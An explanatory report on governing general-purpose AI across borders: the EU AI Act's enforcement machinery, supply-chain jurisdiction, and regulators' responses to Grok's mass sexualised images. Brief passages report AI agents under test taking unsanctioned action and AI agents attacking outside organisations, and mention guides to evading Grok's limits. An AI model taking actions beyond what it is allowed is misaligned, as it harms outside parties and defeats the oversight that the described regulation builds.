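# Governing artificial general intelligence across borders and supply chains

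## The problem, the existing tools and the terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can, though there is no agreed definition, and laws on the most capable AI systems use other terms. The companies that build those systems use parts and labour from many countries, sell to customers in almost every line of work, and offer their products nearly everywhere. But a regulator usually has authority only within its own borders, and often over only one sector.

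The mismatch is greatest for governments that host no leading developer. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) studies twenty of them, including Brazil, Kenya, Japan and the EU. Developers in the United States and China build most of the leading models, and other governments have to regulate companies that they can neither license nor tax. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that harm may occur far from the country where a developer trained the system, and that governments differ widely in their capacity to respond. It also lists lost sovereignty, fewer regulatory experiments and slow negotiations as drawbacks of acting together. So it is unclear which of these problems need an international response.

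### One product and its value chain

Suppose a hospital in Portugal buys WardNote, an invented AI assistant that drafts discharge letters and warns doctors about drug interactions. An American firm designed the chips used to train its underlying model, and a Taiwanese factory made them. A Canadian developer trained the model, a large language model, and let the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, examine the model. A cloud company runs the model on servers in Singapore. A software firm in India fine-tuned the model (trained it further on a smaller set of medical texts), built WardNote around it and sold the product to the hospital.

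This sequence of firms and people is the product's value chain. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 3*, a provider is whoever develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and places it on the market. The Canadian company is the provider of the model, the Indian firm is a downstream provider, and the hospital is the deployer. Each stage has some authority close by:

| Stage | Place | Who can act there | What lies beyond them |
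|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | United States | Export-control officials, who can refuse a licence | Most of what the buyer later does with the chips |
| Chip making | Taiwan | Trade and factory inspectors | The model, which does not exist yet |
| Training | Canada | Privacy and competition authorities; a state evaluation institute without enforcement powers | Later changes to the model abroad |
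| Outside testing | United Kingdom | The AI Security Institute, on models that companies choose to submit | Any power to order a change |
| Hosting | Singapore | Data-protection and cybersecurity authorities | How the developer trained the model |
| Adaptation | India | Consumer and data authorities | The base model |
| Use | Portugal | Health, medical-device and data-protection authorities, and those that apply the EU AI Act | Records and staff in the other six places |

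The authorities in the last row are the most likely to hear about an injured patient, but they are far removed from the training records. Contracts add to this distance. The hospital knows the Indian firm, which knows the Canadian developer mostly through its documentation, and hardly anyone can see further along the supply chain. Cobbe and colleagues called this limit the "accountability horizon" in 2023, a term that *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) adopts.

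Older AI products had shorter supply chains. According to Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2025) in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, the developer of a single-task system often worked with the customer and knew the final use. With a general model, a firm can fine-tune it without knowing how its developer built it, and the developer may not know that the firm exists. Wang and colleagues do not conclude that responsibility therefore disappears. A few upstream companies supply nearly everyone else and keep control of core components, so a regulator has a small number of firms to target. That control weakens when a developer publishes an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify.

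### AGI and general-purpose AI

European law uses a category much wider than AGI. The EU AI Act, the Union's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, covers any "general-purpose AI model", meaning a model that shows significant generality, competently performs a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different products. *Recital 99* gives large generative models as the typical example, so the category includes the models behind ordinary chatbots. *Recital 97* distinguishes a model from the AI systems built on it, so the Canadian model and WardNote are separate legal objects. The Act adds duties about "systemic risk" for the most capable models, triggered mainly when training compute passes a threshold.

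An AGI on sale would almost certainly meet this definition, while most models that meet it fall well short of AGI. However, the definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, according to the full text quoted on the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur's *General-purpose AI models* page. On a plain reading, this exception would cover an AGI that a laboratory kept for its own research.

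General models are hard to regulate because most existing rules are written for particular purposes. Systems that screen job applicants, score borrowers or vet tenants all help someone make a decision about a person, and they raise similar worries about fairness and explanation, so a legislature can write one set of rules for all of them. A general model can screen applicants too, but it can also write children's stories, draft legal documents and produce computer code, which raise different worries, such as unsuitable content, invented case law and security holes. These uses share only the technical features of the model, such as its size or the amount of computation used to train it. Wang and colleagues argue that rules based on such features are broad but shallow, because the features are poor proxies for harm.

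Testing has a similar problem. A test of a credit-scoring system has an obvious target (whether the borrower repaid), a known range of inputs, and a result that a second tester can reproduce. A general model has no single target, so evaluators give it sets of questions meant to represent broad abilities. Its score may predict little about how well it does a particular job, especially after someone else has fine-tuned it. For example, a good mark on a medical examination is weak evidence that WardNote will catch a dangerous drug combination in a Portuguese discharge letter.

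Wang and colleagues therefore want regulators to focus mainly on uses and consequences. By contrast, Schwab and colleagues observe that training fixes certain capabilities, which every product built on the model inherits and nobody can see by looking at one application. Whether a model can produce sexual imagery of children, for instance, depends on its training data and safety tuning. The two positions partly overlap, because Wang and colleagues accept technical criteria when rules about use are impractical, the risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and the benefits of the criteria exceed their harms. By that test, WardNote's clinical errors seem to be a matter for health regulators, while a model's ability to help someone make a biological weapon would be a candidate for rules on the model itself.

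### Three kinds of jurisdiction

If the Portuguese authorities decide that the fault lies in the Canadian model, their position depends on a distinction between three kinds of jurisdiction. *The Restatement and the Law of Jurisdiction* (Ryngaert, 2021) takes this distinction from the *Restatement (Fourth)*, an American summary of foreign relations law. Jurisdiction to prescribe is a state's authority to make law for persons, property or conduct. Jurisdiction to adjudicate is its authority to apply law to persons or things, mainly through courts and tribunals. Jurisdiction to enforce is its authority to compel people to comply.

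A state can have the power to prescribe, meaning to apply its laws to conduct abroad, without the power to enforce those laws there. The classic source is the *Lotus* case of 1927, between France and Turkey, which followed a collision at sea. The Permanent Court of International Justice found no general ban on a state applying its laws to acts abroad, but held that a state may not exercise power on another's territory unless some rule permits it. *Jurisdiction in Cyberspace* (van Benthem, Kulesza and colleagues, 2024) explains that the restriction on enforcement still stands, but the freedom to legislate has narrowed because a state now needs a link to the conduct. One possible link is a substantial effect at home. It is unclear how large that effect must be, and one can argue that nearly everything online affects nearly everything else.

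The EU AI Act makes full use of the power to prescribe. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), it covers providers that place systems or models on the EU market, wherever they are established, and output used within the EU. So the Act can bind the Canadian developer. But a Portuguese inspector has no authority to demand the training logs in Canada unless Canada consents. At home, authorities can still order the hospital to stop using WardNote, keep it off the market, or pursue whatever assets and subsidiaries the developer has within reach.

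That power is considerable against a company that wants European customers. But *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that domestic rules do not reach a foreign provider that never sells into the territory, or a state that hosts a model for its own use. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) provides criteria for checking which governments have gone beyond writing rules, including whether a state has issued rulings on foreign AI providers since 2024 and whether it has joined investigations or shared information with other countries.

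A claim can also fail on territorial grounds before enforcement comes up. Getty Images sued Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, in London over its use of Getty's pictures. Getty dropped the part of its case about training after admitting that it had no evidence of training in the UK (Tobitt, 2025). The judge wrote that Getty might bring such a claim where the training took place, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Both companies were before the court, but no British rule covered what one of them had done abroad. Getty's remaining copyright argument failed because the judge did not regard the model's weights (its trained parameters) as an infringing copy, and in December 2025 Getty received permission to appeal on that point. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) pointed out that even if Getty wins, developers might still be able to avoid liability, since the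 weights enter Britain only with the downloadable version, while users of the web version connect to servers elsewhere.

### Regulatory arbitrage and the export of rules

Serving British customers only from foreign servers would be a form of regulatory arbitrage. The term usually means moving a business to escape stricter rules, but a firm can also stay where it is and change its product. In an example from Wang and colleagues, European rules on genetically modified crops targeted recombinant DNA technology, so seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation, which also alter crops' genes and may be no safer. The drafters of the AI Act expected evasion. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) quotes the Act's Recital 22, which extends the Act to certain foreign providers and deployers expressly to prevent circumvention.

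Governments that fear regulatory arbitrage can align their rules, but they also have their own industries to protect. In *AI regulation*, Lancieri (2025) expects states and companies to weigh the risk of arbitrage against the risk of fragmentation, and expects some harmonisation within groups of countries that share interests.

The contrary claim, known as the "Brussels Effect", is that a large market's rules spread to other markets. Companies that rebuilt their data systems to satisfy the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, for example, had little reason to run a weaker version elsewhere. Schwab and colleagues report a dispute over whether the same will happen with AI. Christoph (2026) argues that providers can comply market by market, keeping the model identical but giving Europeans full documentation and everyone else the minimum. Iradukunda (2025) argues instead that the safety measures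 in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models apply to the model itself, and that building a separate model for each market costs too much.

Whether an EU duty has effects outside Europe seems to depend mainly on whether it changes the model or only its documentation. A duty that alters training will probably have such effects, while a duty to publish a summary may not. Christoph partly concedes this for the most advanced models, provided that the EU specifies its requirements early enough. Schwab and colleagues find that other jurisdictions have adopted the EU's category of high-risk uses in their laws, but that none has adopted its category of general-purpose models by name. Their finding concerns lawmakers, and companies may behave differently.

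### The existing tools

A compliance programme is the set of documents, assessments and internal controls a firm uses to show that it meets a rule. It fits what *Regulatory Markets* (2023) calls management-based regulation, in which a firm must evaluate its own risks and plan how to manage them. Under performance-based regulation, the authority sets a result and leaves the method to the firm, which is difficult when nobody has agreed what a passing result would be. Schwab and colleagues found 136 provisions on evaluating AI in their twenty jurisdictions. Ninety provide for self-assessment, and only six are in binding law. (Their abstract finds no binding evaluation duty on model developers outside the EU, but their chapter on evaluation counts Article 30 of South Korea's 2025 Framework Act as one.) Fewer than a quarter of the provisions on risk assessment require anyone to share the result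 with a named authority.

Sectoral regulators each oversee one field, such as medicine, banking, data protection or online safety. They know their field, and many can fine a firm or withdraw its licence. About four in five of the bodies that Schwab and colleagues mapped had their mandates before general-purpose AI arrived, so their powers tend to cover a model's users but not its maker. Banking supervisors, for example, expect each institution to validate its own models, as *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) describes. When many banks rely on the same outside model, some of that validation could be done centrally. But the supplier may change the model in an update, and someone then has to notice and decide whether to validate it again.

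Voluntary codes are commitments that a firm may decline to sign. Governments can produce them quickly, and companies may accept terms in a code that they would oppose in a statute. Their influence varies widely by country. A Canadian expert told Schwab and colleagues that Canada's code has little effect because the major frontier developers have not signed it. A Japanese interviewee said that companies there treat ministry guidance as mandatory.

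### When anyone looks

These tools can apply at different times. A check before release can keep a dangerous product off the market, but it takes place before most of the model's uses exist. California's vetoed bill SB 1047 would have required developers to assess before release whether a model could cause critical harm. Wang and colleagues object that much depends on what users and downstream firms do later.

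Ex post inspection takes place after a system's release or after an injury. Inspectors can examine real events, but they come too late to protect the first victims. Much current law works this way. Schwab and colleagues find that prohibitions address what someone does with a system nearly four times as often as what a system can do.

Continuous verification means ongoing checks, during training and use, that a developer or state is keeping a commitment. It could catch an update to WardNote that a check before release would miss. It could also cover the period before release, which is no longer safe. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute disclosed nineteen events, across ten evaluation runs, in which AI agents under test took unsanctioned action. Continuous verification requires an outsider to have lasting access to a developer's systems, by inspection or by technical means, which developers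 and their governments have reasons to refuse.

### Five questions for any regime

Comparing a statute, a code, an export control and a treaty proposal requires asking the same five questions of each. WardNote shows why these questions have separate answers.

- Who is bound? A rule for hospitals binds the Portuguese deployer and leaves the Canadian developer alone. A code binds whoever signed it.
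- Who can see what happens? The developer holds the training records and the hospital holds the patient files. A regulator may have neither, or may have a report that the developer wrote about itself.
- When can they see it? An authority that learns of a fault during training has choices that are gone once the product is on the wards.
- Who can stop it? Portugal can halt use in its own hospitals. Stopping the training run takes the developer, or a government with power over the developer, its data centre or its chips. If the weights are public, nobody can recall every copy.
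- Who pays? This covers the cost of testing and supervision as well as compensation for an injured patient. Fine-tuning blends the work of several firms into one product, and Wang and colleagues expect courts to need long and expensive inquiries to establish whose change did the damage.

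## The EU AI Act: a compliance regime that binds foreign developers

Under Article 2, the EU AI Act's duties apply to developers that place a model on the EU market, even if they have no employees or servers in Europe.

What counts as placing a model on the market is less clear. A company that sells Europeans access to its model plainly does so. But the Canadian developer in the WardNote example sold its model to a firm in India, and only the Indian firm sold anything to Portugal. A commentary on artificialintelligenceact.eu favours treating the model as on the EU market in such a case, because Recital 97 extends the duties to models that form part of an AI system. This reading has not yet been confirmed in practice. If it is wrong, a developer could avoid the Act by selling only to intermediaries outside the EU.

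Article 54 requires a developer from outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative there before selling in the EU, which gives the Commission a contact in Europe. The representative checks that the developer has drawn up the required technical documentation, keeps a copy for ten years after the model goes on sale, and answers requests from the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. If the representative has reason to think the developer is breaking the Act, it must end the arrangement and tell the AI Office why. However, the representative holds only paperwork, while the model and the training records stay abroad, and the developer pays any fine.

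### Two levels of duty

The lower level covers every general-purpose model. Under the working test in the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under AI Act*, a model is general-purpose if it can generate language and its training took more than 10^23 operations (single additions or multiplications). Article 53 requires the provider of such a model to keep technical documentation for the authorities, tell downstream firms what the model can and cannot do, adopt a policy on copyright, and publish a summary of the training content. The second duty would help the Indian firm behind WardNote. According to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), developers of open-source models can be exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses systemic risk, but the other two always apply.

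The higher level starts at 10^25 operations, a hundred times the lower threshold. Ten thousand chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second would reach that figure in about twelve days. Under Article 51, a model above this threshold counts as having "high-impact capabilities", and therefore systemic risk, unless its provider persuades the Commission otherwise. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk, and it is reviewing the threshold itself.

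Article 55 adds four duties for these models. The provider must:

- evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave);
- assess and mitigate systemic risks;
- document serious incidents and report them;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

Training compute is a crude measure of danger, for the reasons Wang and colleagues gave, but a developer can calculate it before training ends. The Act can therefore require a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will cross the threshold, and the Commission can learn of a model months before any customer does. But it may not learn of every model because, besides the exclusion for prototypes, Article 2(6) exempts models that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development, as gdpr.blog.hu's *Deep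 dive into the AI Act part 7* (2024) points out. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, has said that the rules cover the life cycle of models, but that seems true only of models intended for the market.

The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Developers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to publish their training summaries, according to Pinsent Masons' *EU AI Act copyright template*.

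### The Code of Practice

Article 55 requires developers to assess and mitigate systemic risks without specifying a method or an acceptable level of risk. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the EU published on 10 July 2025, supplies a method. Two of its chapters, on transparency and copyright, are for all providers. The third, on safety and security, is for providers of models with systemic risk. A company that signs it agrees to go through roughly these steps:

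1. Write a framework that explains how it will assess and limit systemic risks, give it to the AI Office, and review it at least once a year.
2. Identify the risks of each model. Four are compulsory: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The company must also look for others.
3. Analyse each risk by testing the model, working out how harm could come about, and monitoring use after release. Independent outside evaluators normally take part, with exceptions for a model no riskier than one already assessed and for a company that searched and found nobody qualified.
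4. Compare the results with criteria set in advance, leave a margin for error, and go ahead only if the risk is acceptable.
5. Add safeguards to the model's behaviour and protect its weights from theft.
6. Send the AI Office a report on the model, normally by the day of release, with the test results and the reasons for releasing it.
7. Assign responsibility for these risks inside the company, and report serious incidents within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm.

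Step four is especially important because each company writes its own criteria. The AI Office can object to them, but two signatories could reach different decisions about equally dangerous models while both following the Code.

A company that signs the Code mainly gains a ready-made way to show that it complies. A company that does not sign has the same legal duties but must show in some other way that it meets them. Under Article 101, the Commission must also take commitments made in the Code into account when it sets a fine. The article does not specify whether these commitments count for or against the company, so an honest effort to keep them might lower a fine, while breaking them might raise it.

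*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the Code. xAI, which Soares lists under the name of its social network X, signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. In early July 2025, The Decoder's *No grace period, no pause* (2025) reported that Alphabet, Google's parent company, had joined Meta in calling the Code unworkable, and that Mistral was among more than 45 companies asking for a two-year delay to the Act. The Commission refused, and both Google and Mistral signed soon afterwards. This suggests that companies sign a voluntary code more readily when the law behind it applies anyway. The contrast with Canada's code, which the major frontier developers have not signed, also suggests this, though Canada is a much smaller market.

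### From a question to a fine

National authorities enforce much of the AI Act, but only the Commission can enforce the rules on general-purpose models (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). The Portuguese authorities could therefore deal with WardNote but would have to leave its underlying model to the AI Office. If the Canadian developer had also built WardNote, the AI Office would supervise both the model and the product. As a downstream provider, the Indian firm can complain to the Commission under Article 89(2) that the model's developer has broken Articles 53 to 55. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) describes how to submit such a complaint.

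The European Commission's formal powers begin with a request for information under *Article 91*. It may ask a provider for the documentation required by Articles 53 and 55, or for any other information it needs to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and the provider or its representative must supply the information. Before the request is sent, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider.

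The next step is to evaluate the model itself. According to the text on ai-act-law.eu, Article 92 allows this if the information from the company is insufficient to judge its compliance, or if the AI Office wants to investigate systemic risks. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how evaluations work. The Commission can demand access to the model's weights, its source code and the machines that host it, including access beyond what the developer's own employees have. It can make the developer switch off logging of what the evaluators do, which presumably stops the company from learning the tests. It can also appoint outside experts, after considering any contracts they had with AI providers over at least the previous twelve months.

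These rules solve much of the problem of the Portuguese inspector who cannot demand training logs in Canada. The Commission still has no power to enter a Canadian building, but it can make access a condition of doing business in the European market and fine a company that refuses.

*Article 93* then allows the European Commission to request that a provider take measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, mitigate a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The compliance power does not cover Article 55, which contains the most demanding duties. Before requesting mitigation, the Commission must have evaluated the model and found "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk. So if a developer's risk assessment looks inadequate, the Commission can ask more questions or begin the process of fining the company, but its specific power to demand better safeguards depends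 on its ability to test the model. Oddly, the text sets no such condition for restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model, only the general requirement that any measure be necessary and appropriate.

Under the implementing regulation, the Commission can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and an apparent breach of the Act.

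The last step is a fine, none of which compensates an injured patient. Article 101 sets the maximum at 3% of worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million figure matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. For a developer with a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum is $600 million. Using the previous year's turnover favours companies that are growing quickly. If the same developer's turnover has since doubled to $40 billion, the maximum is still $600 million, or 1.5% of its current turnover.

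The Commission can fine a company only if it finds that the company acted intentionally or negligently. It must first send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages. The Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission has five years from the conduct to impose a fine. Each investigative step restarts that period, normally up to a total of ten years, during which a company could release several generations of models.

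### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler's firm acts as the European representative of model providers, so he was well placed to know. A legal briefing on Mondaq gives 29 August, but that cannot be right, because a Commission spokesman confirmed the requests on 26 August, as quoted in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). The later date may come from a LinkedIn post by Virkkunen, which Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* places on the weekend of 29 and 30 August.

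Accounts also differ on how many companies received questions. The spokesman said more than 30, in the United States, Europe and Asia. According to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, Virkkunen later said that about ten companies with the most advanced models received questions about safety, and about twenty others received questions about copyright and training data. The Mondaq briefing puts more than 30 in the copyright group alone. Virkkunen's figures fit the spokesman's total better.

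The Commission's safety questions covered how developers protect their models and physical infrastructure, including against theft by people or other AI systems, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). The Commission also asked what access developers give outside evaluators, what they do with the evaluators' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model after release. It enclosed guidance on how an outside evaluation should work. A company could not answer these questions by sending a copy of its safety framework, because they concern whether it carries out the procedures it has described.

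The copyright requests went to companies that had not published a detailed training summary and had not taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. Summaries were already missing in March 2026, when *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found none from OpenAI, Google or xAI. Of the five summaries it reviewed from other developers, four passed and only the one for Microsoft's Phi model failed. Hugging Face and the Swiss AI project behind Apertus both passed, so it is hard to argue that the task is too difficult for a large company. Some of the omissions may be lawful, since developers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for older models.

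At first the Commission would not name any recipient. In October, Virkkunen confirmed to the German news agency dpa that the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies, as Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported.

On the text of the AI Act, the companies had to answer the Commission's requests, though there has been some confusion about this. The letters were titled "Simple request for information", and the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, also called them simple requests, according to TecnoAndroid's *AI Act, la Commissione UE scrive a oltre 30 aziende di IA*. In some EU procedures, a company may ignore a simple request. The Mondaq briefing describes such a procedure in the AI Act itself, where a company may decline a simple request but not one made by formal decision. That procedure applies to certain AI systems under Article 75. The requests to model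 providers came under Article 91, which does not make this distinction, and Article 101 lists failure to comply with an Article 91 request as a ground for a fine. Virkkunen had said earlier that requests would "become mandatory" once the Commission's powers took effect in August, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

By October the Commission was reviewing the companies' replies. In November it sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their AI agents had attacked outside organisations.

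### Declarations and dialogue

Critics argue that this system still relies too heavily on what companies report about themselves. In November 2026 three civil-society groups (The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain), joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, wrote to EU leaders. They argued that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations, and that the EU should be able to verify claims such as those about compute use and evaluation results (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). They also wanted the Commission to follow its information requests with its other powers where necessary, including evaluations, removal from the market and fines.

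The EU AI Act's stricter duties begin at 10^25 operations of training compute, and developers count the operations themselves. A company that reported 9 × 10^24 would fall below the threshold, and the Commission would need the training records, or good evidence from elsewhere, to show that the figure was wrong.

In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the European Commission calls technical compliance dialogues "a first tool of choice" and expects them to intensify, reserving its formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough. It argues that most of the relevant providers have signed the Code and are applying it, and that since August 2025 the dialogues have given the AI Office information and improved how companies assess risk. This argument has some merit, because without an agreed pass mark for safety, a regulator that began with fines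 would be punishing companies for missing a standard it could not yet state. Engineers may also be more candid in a technical meeting than lawyers are in a formal reply.

The evidence so far seems to support the critics on at least one point. Some of the largest developers had not published a training summary seven months after the duty to do so took effect, even though this is the easiest duty to check, since anyone can look for the summary on the company's website. The companies that then received the copyright requests had stayed out of the dialogue. Dialogue appears to work with companies that take part, but it gives the AI Office little reason to be confident that companies are meeting duties that outsiders cannot check.

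The safety questions are harder to judge, because neither the replies nor the Commission's assessment of them is public. The Commission has accepted part of the criticism, though. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that in September it was building secure test environments to examine advanced models itself, rather than relying only on what providers report. The Commission previously depended on providers' goodwill for access. TVN24's *Giganci AI w dialogu z UE* reported that in the spring of 2026 OpenAI was offering to let the Commission examine a new model, while talks with Anthropic had not reached the question of access after four or five meetings. Since August the Commission has been able to demand access from both companies.

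### Pressure from Washington and the staff in Brussels

Using these powers is politically difficult because many of the companies are American. In July 2026, shortly before the powers took effect, the Commission announced a fine of €890 million against Google under a different law, the Digital Markets Act. President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". Researchers and civil-society groups urged the Commission to use its AI powers anyway, arguing that the regime's credibility depends on imposing penalties in appropriate cases. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the appeal, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years.

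It is hard to tell how much the threat has influenced the Commission. It started with information requests, but a new regulator under no pressure would be expected to do the same. The Google case at least shows that the Commission will fine a large American company, and in September Google stopped favouring its other services in search results. Fining a model developer would be harder, because the Commission would have to defend a judgement about systemic risk, on which experts disagree, against a company that knows its model far better than officials do.

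A Commission official told Soares that the AI Office had 145 staff in July 2026, including 34 in its regulation and compliance team and 38 in its AI safety team. The safety group has about ten companies, so the office has fewer than four safety specialists for each, and those specialists have other work. Pour Demain had recommended at least 160 people by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Touzet proposes addressing the shortage by concentrating on the few developers with the most capable models, without waiting for a major incident.

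A scientific panel of 60 outside experts advises the AI Office, can alert it to systemic risks, and can ask the Commission to request information from a provider. The AI Office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing. But Virkkunen has acknowledged that advanced models are becoming harder to evaluate, and that evaluating them takes time and a high level of expertise. The Commission has proposed 38 more enforcement posts at the AI Office, but these depend on the EU's 2027 budget.

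## Grok's sexualised images: many sectoral regulators and one system

The European Commission could not enforce its rules on general-purpose models until August 2026. Grok began generating images that showed strangers undressed on a social network in December 2025, so the response came from authorities responsible for online platforms, personal data or crime.

xAI, one of Elon Musk's companies, makes Grok, a chatbot that also generates images. Musk owns the social network X too, and X's users can tag Grok in a public post and get its answer underneath. Anyone reading the thread can see the picture as soon as Grok has made it.

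### The images and the count

On 29 December 2025, X gave its users a feature that could alter photographs of real people to remove their clothes, put them in bikinis or pose them sexually, according to Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok* dates the surge in sexualised images from 31 December, after Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. X limited the feature to paying users on 8 or 9 January (reports differ). On 14 January it added technical limits on undressing people, though the standalone Grok app reportedly still allowed it, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

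The New York Times (2026) estimated that at least 41% of Grok's posts over nine days, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, sampled 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok made over eleven days. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, CCDH used AI to help classify the sample and found that 12,995 images, or 65%, were sexualised. This scales up to about three million images, or 190 a minute. CCDH's total also includes images of men and children, and its estimate for women alone, almost two million, is closer to the Times's figure.

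CCDH estimated that there were 23,338 sexualised images of children. The estimate rests on about a hundred sampled images, so chance alone could move it by roughly a fifth in either direction. CCDH also did not examine the prompts or the original photographs, or determine whether anyone had consented, according to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, writes of "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. This slightly overstates the evidence, because the figure is an estimate and not a minimum, and a sexualised image of a child does not always meet the legal definition of abuse material.

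For a third count, Paul Bouchaud of AI Forensics collected 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. People in "minimal attire" appeared in 53% of the images, and 81% of those people presented as women, according to Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok* (2026). Google's Gemini model classified 2% as looking 18 or younger. The three counts use different definitions of a sexualised image, but in all of them such images made up a large share of what people used Grok for on X.

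After the restrictions in January, Reuters found that Grok still made sexualised images of people even when users said outright that the subjects had not consented, according to *UK regulator reviews X’s compliance as Grok faces new restrictions* (2026). In June, Wired found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's own website, while guides to getting around the limits circulated openly. *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026), Clubic's report on Wired's findings, adds that SpaceX, by then xAI's parent company, had estimated in a stock-market filing that its legal risks from Grok exceeded €460 million.

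### Who responded

Ofcom, Britain's online-safety regulator, contacted X on 5 January, gave it until 9 January to explain itself, and opened a formal investigation on 12 January, as Mann (2026), in *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes*, reports. The European Commission's spokesman called the images illegal and "appalling" in early January, according to NDTV Profit's *'No Place In Europe'*, and the Commission opened its own case later that month. Other authorities acted under other laws:

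| Authority and law | What it did | Result by early December 2026 | What it could not do |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission, Digital Services Act | Opened a formal investigation of X about four weeks after the launch | No decision | Use this case to regulate Grok where it has no connection to X |
| Ofcom, Online Safety Act | Questioned X after seven days; opened a formal investigation after fourteen | No provisional finding by mid-October; better age checks on X; limits on Grok for UK users | Investigate the creation of illegal images in the Grok app |
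| Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), UK data-protection law | Opened a formal investigation into Grok | Still open in October | Deal with harms outside data protection |
| Paris prosecutor, French criminal law | Widened an existing inquiry into X in early January | A criminal inquiry, with any penalty a matter for the courts | Supervise the design of a product |
| Indonesia and Malaysia, national internet rules | Temporarily blocked Grok in January | No access for domestic users during the blocks | Protect anyone abroad |
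| California's attorney general, state law | Opened an investigation in January and sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter | A demand for xAI to stop | Enforce the demand without a court |

Two weeks is fast for a regulator. But CCDH's count covers the eleven days between the feature's launch and X's decision to restrict it to paying users, so Grok had already made the three million images when Ofcom and the Commission opened their investigations.

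### Ofcom and the Grok app

Ofcom's case is against X, over content on the social network. According to Mondaq's *Ofcom's Investigations Into AI Platforms* (2026), the Online Safety Act treats an AI-generated picture that someone shares on X as user content, so X has the same duties for it as for any other picture. X must assess the risk of illegal content before it significantly changes its service, take proportionate steps to keep the worst material away from users, and quickly remove illegal content once it learns of it. If X has broken these duties, Ofcom can order specific remedies and fine it up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases, Ofcom can ask a court to make advertisers and payment firms withdraw or to have the site blocked in the UK.

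The Act applies differently when someone makes the same picture in the Grok app and shares it with nobody. It excludes a chatbot if users can talk only to the chatbot, it does not search several websites, and it cannot generate pornography. Grok could generate pornography, so some of the Act's child-protection duties seem to apply to the app. But Ofcom has said since January that gaps in how the Act covers chatbots prevent it from investigating the creation of illegal images there.

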